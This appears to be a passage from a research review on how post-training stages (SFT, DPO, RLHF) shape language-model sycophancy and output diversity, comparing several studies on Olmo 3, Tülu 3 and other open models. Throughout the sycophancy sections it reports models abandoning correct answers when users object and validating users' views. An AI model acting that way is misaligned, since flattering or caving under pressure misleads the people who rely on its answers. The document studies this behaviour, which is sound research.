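| OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B (6.7) | Qwen 3 14B (5.3) | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B (5.3) | Qwen 3 4B (6.7) | −0.2 | 24.5 |

The OLMo 2 pairs support the explanation well. The smaller model was more sycophantic, and the student caved more often when the smaller model's answers were preferred. The last two rows don't fit, because Qwen 3 14B caved slightly less than Qwen 3 4B, yet preferring the 14B model's answers nearly doubled how often the student caved. Some other difference between larger and smaller models must also matter, and it may account for part of the overall correlation.

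Tülu 3 8B is a stronger test of the teachers' influence. Ai2 had a model judge its preference pairs, and the official model caved 11.4% of the time after SFT and 7.0% after DPO. Blank and colleagues used the same SFT checkpoint and prompts but had the two Qwen models write new answers. After DPO on these pairs, the model caved 27.0% of the time.

Removing suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues dropped up to 60,000 pairs, nearly a quarter of the data, using a method for tracing behaviour to training data. Goodfire had used a related method to restore many of Olmo 3's refusals by dropping 5% of the pairs. The number of pairs did matter, as random sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 delta-learning pairs gave sycophancy rates of 14.3%, 27.3% and 33.0%. A filter can find pairs that reward compliance because they contain a visible refusal, but it is harder to filter out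 a slight difference between two models that is spread over everything they write.

### Three benchmarks and three model families

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three published benchmarks:

- SycEval asks questions in mathematics and medicine, and the user argues for a wrong answer. The score is the share of correct answers that the model then gives up.
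- The opinion tests of Perez and colleagues measure how often the model sides with a view that the user has stated. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects the user's self-image when it gives advice, for example by validating their feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise.

In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. On ELEPHANT, most of the increase came during SFT, when Olmo 3's score rose from 53% to 84%. People who answered the same advice questions validated the user's feelings 19% of the time, compared with 84% for the Olmo 3 SFT model.

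Comparing training stages by the ratio of their scores may understate the importance of preference tuning, because the scores start high. On the opinion tests, the score of Olmo 3's base model was 88% of the DPO model's. Counting only points above the neutral 50%, Tülu 3's score after SFT was 83% of its later score, compared with 92% using full scores.

The ELEPHANT average also leaves out some of the largest changes, so it suggests more stability than there was. It excludes the scores for indirectness and for accepting the user's framing on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On those posts, DPO made Olmo 3 more indirect (from 66% to 84%) but less willing to accept the poster's framing (from 88% to 71%).

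Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each final model's internal activity that distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies, then measured how strongly the training examples activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets, and datasets built around personas tended to score highly.

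These averages are little help in understanding DPO, which learns from the difference between two answers. The chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. This is consistent with Blank and colleagues' explanation, although neither result shows how much the difference contributed.

### Deference in the prompt and caving in conversation

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers have used "sycophancy" to describe two different behaviours, deferring to a claim in the original prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and giving up an answer after the user objects. They tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo 2, Tülu 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

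They also separated how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The model's lead is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its own answer and of the answer the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead:

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggested answer 10%, the right answer leads by log 8, or 2.1, in log-odds. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward the user's answer doesn't change the model's choice. If the probabilities are 50% and 30%, the lead is only 0.5, so the same shift is enough to change it. A model can therefore switch to the user's answer less often even if suggestions shift its log-odds just as much.

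Post-training made the models firmer, multiplying their median lead by 2 to 20, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy changed much less. But base models already ranked sources. For example, a professor's claim moved them more than one from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of claims in each base model and the released models trained from it, and the same claim had the stronger effect in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so part of this influence isn't deference.

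The pattern was different when the user pushed back in conversation. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up more answers than its base model, even when both were equally confident in them. The released models gave up their least confident answers more than half the time. DPO had no consistent effect. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave up answers most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at each stage.

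An objection that named another answer was much more effective. Post-trained models adopted the suggested answer on 12–52% of questions when "I think the answer is X" was in the original prompt, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo 2 changed even its most confident answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter of its most confident answers, so post-training doesn't have to make models comply indiscriminately.

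The study covered only multiple-choice answers without written reasoning. The conversation test also excluded one of the four base models, OLMo 2, because it stopped answering with a letter.

### How much models yield, and on which questions

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covers 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 training paths. The main test used 240 short accounts of moral behaviour. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated the opposite opinion, questioned the verdict or made a neutral remark.

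The neutral remark is a control, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned 46% of the verdicts after a neutral remark. Huang and Cai counted only the additional changes under pressure. For the finished Olmo 3 7B base model, an opposing opinion raised the share of abandoned verdicts by 54 percentage points over the neutral remark.

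Most of the models already yielded in this way before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps, just as Ai2 introduced instruction data late in pretraining. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, yielded little until SFT, which raised the effect from 10 to 27 points. The effect changed by a median of 11 points between base model and release, rising in some models and falling in others.

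Post-training had more influence on which questions a model yielded on. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict which questions the released model would yield on. In the table, 0 means that a checkpoint's reactions to an opposing opinion don't improve on the prediction made from its answers without pressure, and 1 means that they remove all of that prediction's error.

| Source of the prediction | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B |
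|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Its own SFT checkpoint | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Its own DPO checkpoint | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Best other assistant from the same base | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The DPO checkpoint has an advantage because it is the closest to the released model, and reinforcement learning changed these patterns little. Still, the gap between SFT and DPO shows that DPO changed which questions were vulnerable, even where the average hardly moved. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant, although both are built on Llama 3.1 8B.

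The researchers presented both verdicts as the user's opinion, so half of the changes on questions with a clear answer were corrections. Their scores therefore measure how easily a user can sway a model, not how often the user leads it to a wrong answer.

### The same checkpoints on different tests

The table combines percentage scores from Blank and colleagues (first two rows) and Yang and colleagues (last three). The final models were also trained with reinforcement learning.

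| Test | Olmo 3 7B: SFT | DPO | Final | Tülu 3 8B: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection without an alternative | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Objection naming a wrong option | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| SycEval | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

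The two groups mostly agree on the direction of DPO's effect. DPO raised four of the five scores for Olmo 3 and lowered four of the five for Tülu 3, although a few of the changes are very small. Yao and colleagues also found that DPO reduced caving in Tülu 3. The groups differ mainly on the size of the effect in Olmo 3, where DPO added 19 points on one test and 3 on another.

Much of this comes from what the user says. Every rebuttal in SycEval names an answer, and Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint already followed 97.5% of objections that named an option, so DPO could hardly raise that rate. Half of the rebuttals come before the question, so they test deference to a claim in the prompt, which base models already show and which Yao and colleagues trace to pretraining. Blank and colleagues' main test includes neither objections that name an option nor claims made before the question.

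The choice of questions also matters. Blank and colleagues used only questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly, which were 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042. Models' answers to such easy questions are probably hard to change, which would keep the SFT rate low and leave DPO plenty of room to raise it. Yang and colleagues tested each model on the questions it had answered correctly, including some where its answer may have been easier to change.

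A low starting level also makes the same checkpoints look different under Yang and colleagues' ratio. In Blank and colleagues' main test, Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint had only 40% of the DPO checkpoint's score. Starting levels can't explain everything, because DPO multiplied the odds of caving by about 3.2 in that test and by only 1.15 on SycEval.

Huang and Cai's results are consistent with this account but don't settle it. From base model to release, Olmo 3 7B Instruct became less likely to yield on moral accounts but more likely to yield on factual claims, where the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 39 to 50 points. Researchers who tested only moral accounts would have concluded that post-training made the model less sycophantic.

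### What remains in conflict

The four groups still disagree about base models. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep their answers when a user simply objects. Huang and Cai found that Olmo 3 7B, which Yao and colleagues did not test, began to yield to bare challenges in the later part of pretraining. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave in about half the time. One reason may be that many recent base models were trained on instruction data, so a model called "base" may already have had some training as an assistant.

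Training can also reduce sycophancy about facts while increasing it about opinions. DPO on a single set of preference pairs made Tülu 3 less likely to give up a correct answer but 7 points more likely to side with a user's opinion. In Olmo 3, the largest rise in agreement with opinions, nearly 12 points, came during reinforcement learning. Preferences could still be the cause, because that stage included chat prompts, and a model scored the answers to them.

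Sycophancy that appears after SFT may still come indirectly from preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that preference-tuned models generated much of the SFT data. An open model may pick up sycophancy from them, as the students in *Imprinting* picked up their teachers' attitudes to safety. To separate this influence from the effect of the SFT objective, researchers would need to compare SFT on human-written answers with SFT on answers from preference-tuned models.

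### What each result implies for a fix

Blank and colleagues recommend that the models writing the chosen and rejected answers be about equally sycophantic. In practice, developers could have a judge choose between answers from a large pool, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the judged half of Olmo 3's pairs still raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. Using a judge also gives up one advantage of delta learning, which is that it doesn't need one.

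A model that matches its teachers on one sycophancy test may not match them on another. Qwen 3 32B gave in far more often than Qwen 3 0.6B when the user offered no alternative, but less often when the user named a wrong option (54% versus 59%).

Reversing the labels doesn't solve the problem either. The model that gave in only 0.6% of the time after a plain objection still gave in to 82% of objections that named an option. Its MMLU accuracy also fell from 56% to 39%, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice.

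Yang and colleagues argue that the remedy should begin with pretraining and SFT data. Their results suggest examining persona datasets first, although they did not retrain a model without those datasets. SFT can raise sycophancy, but the Olmo 3 results show that careful SFT data would not prevent a later preference stage from raising it.

Yao and colleagues' results are a reason not to reward stubbornness, since a model can score well on a sycophancy test by holding all its answers more firmly, including the wrong ones. The researchers want a model to keep a firm answer when the user gives no reason, give more weight to credible sources, and yield more readily when it is unsure. None of their checkpoints did all three, but each behavior appeared in some of them.

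Huang and Cai's findings matter most for testing. For Tülu 3 70B, they identified the 20% of questions on which the released model was most sensitive to pressure. A list based on the model's DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list based on another assistant built from the same base model. Developers can therefore use earlier checkpoints of a model to find its weak points, but a test designed around a related model may miss them.

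A more direct remedy would be to add preference pairs in which the user objects to a correct answer and the chosen reply politely stands by it. Ai2's data for Olmo 3 contain almost no such conversations, and none of the four groups trained a model on such pairs. The pairs would also have to include users whose objections are correct, because a model that learned only to stand by its answers would also defend its mistakes.

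## Generalisation and variety of answers under each recipe

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models handle requests unlike those in their training data, and how much their answers vary when many people ask the same thing. Tests of refusals, honesty and sycophancy seldom measure either. The RLHF models generally did better than the SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. But when an RLHF model summarised the same post several times, its summaries were much more alike than an SFT model's.

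Variety matters to a user who wants ten ideas for a story and to a developer who has a model attempt a hard problem many times. On contested questions, a model that always gives the same view could also sway many people toward it.

### SFT, best-of-n sampling and RLHF on new prompts

Kirk and colleagues based all their main models on LLaMA 7B. For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts and on the human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. For instruction following, they used models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, whose SFT data came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

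They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. It uses the same kind of reward model as RLHF but leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

| Task | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts | News articles |
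| Instruction following | New prompts generated like the training prompts | AlpacaEval, and instructions with several linked steps |

GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers. On summaries, best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, for both Reddit posts and news. All three scored lower on news by about the same amount, so RLHF kept its lead over SFT but did not widen it. On instructions, RLHF did best on every test set. Its score fell about as much as the other methods' scores on AlpacaEval, but much less than SFT's on instructions with linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. The evidence that RLHF generalises better to different prompts therefore comes mainly from one test set.

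GPT-4's ratings may also have overstated RLHF's advantage on news. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summary above the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. Human judges preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

### Variety within and across prompts

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They used three scores:

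- the share of distinct word sequences, corrected for length
- the average difference in meaning, based on numerical representations of each summary
- how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other instead of implying each other

Within a single post, RLHF scored far lower than SFT on the first two measures. The third showed no meaningful difference.

The researchers then took one summary of each post to see whether a model wrote in the same way about different subjects. RLHF was again less varied than SFT on some measures, though by much less. Best-of-16 was at least as varied as SFT on the first two measures, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues regard RLHF's lower variety across posts as evidence of "mode collapse", in which a model drifts towards one kind of text whatever the prompt.

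"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models. The diversity metrics it used may not suit long answers. The SFT model was also trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF, so it may have inherited a narrow range of answers.

### Why RLHF concentrates probability and imitation spreads it

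SFT reproduces the proportions in its data, while reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring answer, and this difference affects variety as well as calibration. If people answer a prompt in ten equally common ways and an SFT model gives each answer a probability of 10%, each contributes 0.23 to the average loss. If the model instead gives one of those answers a probability of one in a million, that answer contributes 1.4, and its contribution grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. SFT therefore pushes a model to cover every kind of answer in its data, but it preserves only the variety present there, so a student model trained entirely on one teacher model's examples learns that teacher's range.

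In RLHF, only the KL penalty discourages a model from dropping an answer that scores no better than the others, and its effect is weak. Kirk and colleagues set its weight β to 0.05. If the SFT model gives ten answers a probability of 10% each and RLHF makes it always give the same one, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, and the penalty is about 0.12.

Under the formula for the RLHF optimum, a small difference in reward can greatly change an answer's probability. If one of the ten answers scores 0.2 higher than the other nine, judges would prefer it to any one of them only 55% of the time, yet its optimal probability rises from 10% to 86%. Answers with exactly equal scores would keep their original proportions, but a reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so even small errors in its scores can determine which answer dominates.

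Kirk and colleagues found that raising the penalty weight β reduced variety within prompts and generally made the summaries worse, although the same formula implies that a heavier penalty should preserve more variety. The formula explains why RLHF tends to narrow a model's answers, but it can't be used to predict how much a particular run will narrow them.

### The wrong explanation for text-davinci-002

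The expectation that RLHF makes answers repetitive comes largely from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a widely read blog post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. The post described OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had not been trained with RLHF. When asked "are bugs real?", the model almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while its base model chose fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely.

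Making the sampling moderately more random changed little, and making it much more random produced nonsense. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, the model often returned to the same ending.

The post's original title attributed the behaviour to RLHF. Dozens of people had discussed the behaviour with janus over several months without challenging this explanation. Several people later told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, and janus added a correction. OpenAI then disclosed that it had trained the model by supervised learning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It had used PPO for the next version, text-davinci-003.

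*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more collapse in text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, than in RLHF models, some of which gave more varied outputs than their base models. This shows that supervised training can also make a model repetitive.

This doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of less varied answers, however. The same post describes a summarisation model that Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overtrained against a reward model, whose summaries followed one template and repeated misspellings such as "postponees".

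OpenAI's text-davinci-002 is not a clean example of imitation either, because OpenAI used labellers' ratings to choose which model outputs entered its training data. If a model gives ten kinds of answer and only three earn top marks, SFT on the selected answers teaches it those three. Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 2 similarly combined preferences with a supervised loss. The narrow range of text-davinci-002's answers could have come from the ratings, the demonstrations or the way OpenAI trained on them, and nobody outside the company could test which.

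### Does SFT memorise?

The title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) draws an equally simple contrast. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) challenge the claim that SFT memorises. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on LIMA's examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the five subjects they would test. The model already favoured certain metaphors, and often compared time to a river.

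The researchers then added a single metaphor for each subject. When that metaphor used the model's favourite comparison, the comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the subject. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model didn't learn a metaphor likening time to a sandwich from one example, even though the test prompt was identical to the training prompt. It needed five to seven copies of the example.

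So SFT does memorise, but a model learns text much faster when it already assigns that text a high probability. Gekhman and colleagues had found the same with facts. A teacher model's habits recur far more than seven times in a large synthetic dataset, so this experiment doesn't suggest that student models won't learn them. It also covered only one base model and one kind of writing.

### New kinds of text and human preferences

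In much recent research on SFT and reinforcement learning, models are rewarded for answers that a program can check. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used preference data in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), so their results are more relevant to RLHF. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news. The table shows how often another language model preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summaries to the human-written references. Except where stated, the example summaries and preferences used for training came from Reddit.

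| Training | Reddit (%) | News (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6 | 57.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT on a larger model's news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 |

Each preference method scored about 22 points higher on news than SFT alone, which supports Kirk and colleagues' finding that preference training helps on unfamiliar text. But adding news summaries to the SFT data closed nearly all of this gap, and SFT on a stronger model's news summaries did far better than any method trained only on Reddit preferences. A developer who knows what users will ask for may therefore gain more from suitable examples than from changing the training objective.

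DPO lost 32 points between Reddit and news, while GRPO lost only 4. This may be because DPO's fixed pairs keep reinforcing whatever distinguishes good Reddit summaries from bad ones, while GRPO and PPO train on fresh answers. PPO did worse on Reddit than the SFT model it started from, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to forgetting and unstable training.

The change from Reddit to news was large. Every method transferred about equally well from training on engineering questions to testing on cooking questions.

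### Forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT damaged a model's existing skills more than reinforcement learning did. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen or weaken answers the model already gives, whereas SFT may train the model on text it would almost never write, which requires larger changes to its weights.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same instruction data. In SFT, the model imitated each example answer, while in reinforcement learning it wrote eight answers and earned a higher reward the closer their meaning was to the example. The table shows results for one of the paper's two datasets, a sample of 100,000 instructions from Tülu.

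| Model and training | MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | MATH | HumanEval (programming) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 33.0 | 14.0 | 37.2 | 45.2 |
| SFT | 23.1 | 10.1 | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.7 | 13.8 | 40.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 44.0 | 25.0 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| SFT | 41.6 | 20.0 | 65.2 | 48.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.3 | 24.3 | 56.7 | 53.8 |

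Reinforcement learning preserved more of the base models' knowledge and mathematical ability, but SFT improved programming more. Part of the difference may come from SFT's learning rate, which was 30 times as high as reinforcement learning's for Llama and 10 times as high for Qwen, since a model that changes less usually forgets less and learns less. The training data also mattered, as SFT lowered Llama's MMLU-Pro score by 9.8 points on the first dataset and 3.5 points on the second.

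Developers can also change SFT itself. Jiang and colleagues describe DFT, which multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model gives it, so a token with a probability of 1% has a hundredth of its usual effect. This counteracts SFT's tendency to change the model most in response to unlikely text, and is meant to improve generalisation. However, it also makes the model slower to learn unfamiliar material.

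The advantage of training on a model's own answers should also apply to RLHF, but not to DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Neither method has the reliability of a checkable reward. RLHF can also cause more forgetting than SFT, as plain PPO did on some of InstructGPT's benchmarks.

### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Open checkpoints allow a more direct test of which training stage makes answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's. RL-Zero models are trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

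| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both assistants. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning traces for Think, while the data for Instruct came from more varied sources. Ai2 started Instruct's SFT from the Think SFT model, so this second round of SFT raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. SFT can therefore increase variety too, although some of the recovery may come from retraining a model that had become very narrow.

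DPO then removed much of the variety Instruct had regained. It had little effect on Think, which had little variety left. Variety did not recover when the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning first, so the narrowing was in the weights and did not depend on the format.

The RL-Zero models were trained without a KL penalty and kept most of their variety. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model's answers more alike, at least when the rewards are mostly checkable. But the RL-Zero models solved only 50–61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and some of their variety consisted of different mistakes.

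In other open models, the training stage that reduces variety most is not always the same. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many continuations OLMo 2 models kept open while writing stories. In the 7B model, SFT reduced this number by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13B model, SFT reduced it by 15% and DPO by 26%.

### How much of the loss matters

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers separately. Among those answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained on precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another.

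The loss of variety makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each school mathematics problem raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points. It raised Think's by only 0.4 points, partly because Think had little room to improve. On TruthfulQA, the same method lowered every model's score because the most common answer tended to be the misconception.

In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as seven completely different ones, while those of Think and Instruct were about as varied as two or three. Yet a language model preferred the Think and Instruct stories more than 97% of the time. Comparing one story with another can show this improvement but not the loss of variety.

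### Similar answers from base models

Fortier and colleagues doubt that post-training creates the similarity among answers. They sampled 50 answers from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 to each of 100 open-ended questions. The answers were already very alike after SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more so. Nearly the same questions had the most uniform answers at each stage.

The researchers then gave base models a prompt that began with "Sure! Happy to help" and asked for a metaphor about time. Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and Olmo 3 7B compared it to a thief in 85%. The answers were more varied without that opening.

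This suggests that a base model's output varies partly because the model continues text like many different writers, and that post-training makes it write like only one of them. Instruction data in the pretraining of recent base models may also have contributed, but Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data.

### Restoring variety

More random sampling doesn't restore the variety that training has removed, as janus found with text-davinci-002, though it is the easiest remedy to try. A prompt can help in particular cases, and the same model chose numbers much more evenly when janus had it imitate a Python program.

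Changing the data is more promising. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to avoid training on only one or two teacher models. In their summarisation study, SFT on Reddit users' own summaries gave a variety score of 0.46, and DPO then reduced it to 0.24. With summaries from a larger teacher model, methods that used a fixed dataset scored only 0.07 to 0.08. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed the teacher's pattern of "The article discusses" and "The author argues", compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries. PPO and GRPO kept more variety with the same teacher, scoring 0.22 and 0.25. The teacher's summaries also produced the highest quality scores on news, so a developer may have to choose between quality and variety.

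Other methods change the objective:

- Entropy regularisation rewards a model for spreading its probability. Jiang and colleagues describe a version for SFT called GEM, and others have applied the idea to reinforcement learning.
- Forward KL reverses the usual penalty and averages over the starting model's answers instead of the new model's. As with the SFT loss, the penalty then grows without limit if the new model abandons an answer that the starting model gave.
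- Diversity-aware preference optimisation makes variety part of what preference training rewards.

Karouzos and colleagues think such changes may be necessary, because Think and Instruct ended with similar variety despite their different data. They did not test any of these methods on Olmo 3.

Kirk and colleagues suggested using SFT models where variety matters most, as in story writing. The Olmo 3 results support this only for SFT on varied data, since the Think SFT checkpoint's answers were barely more varied than those of the fully trained Instruct model.
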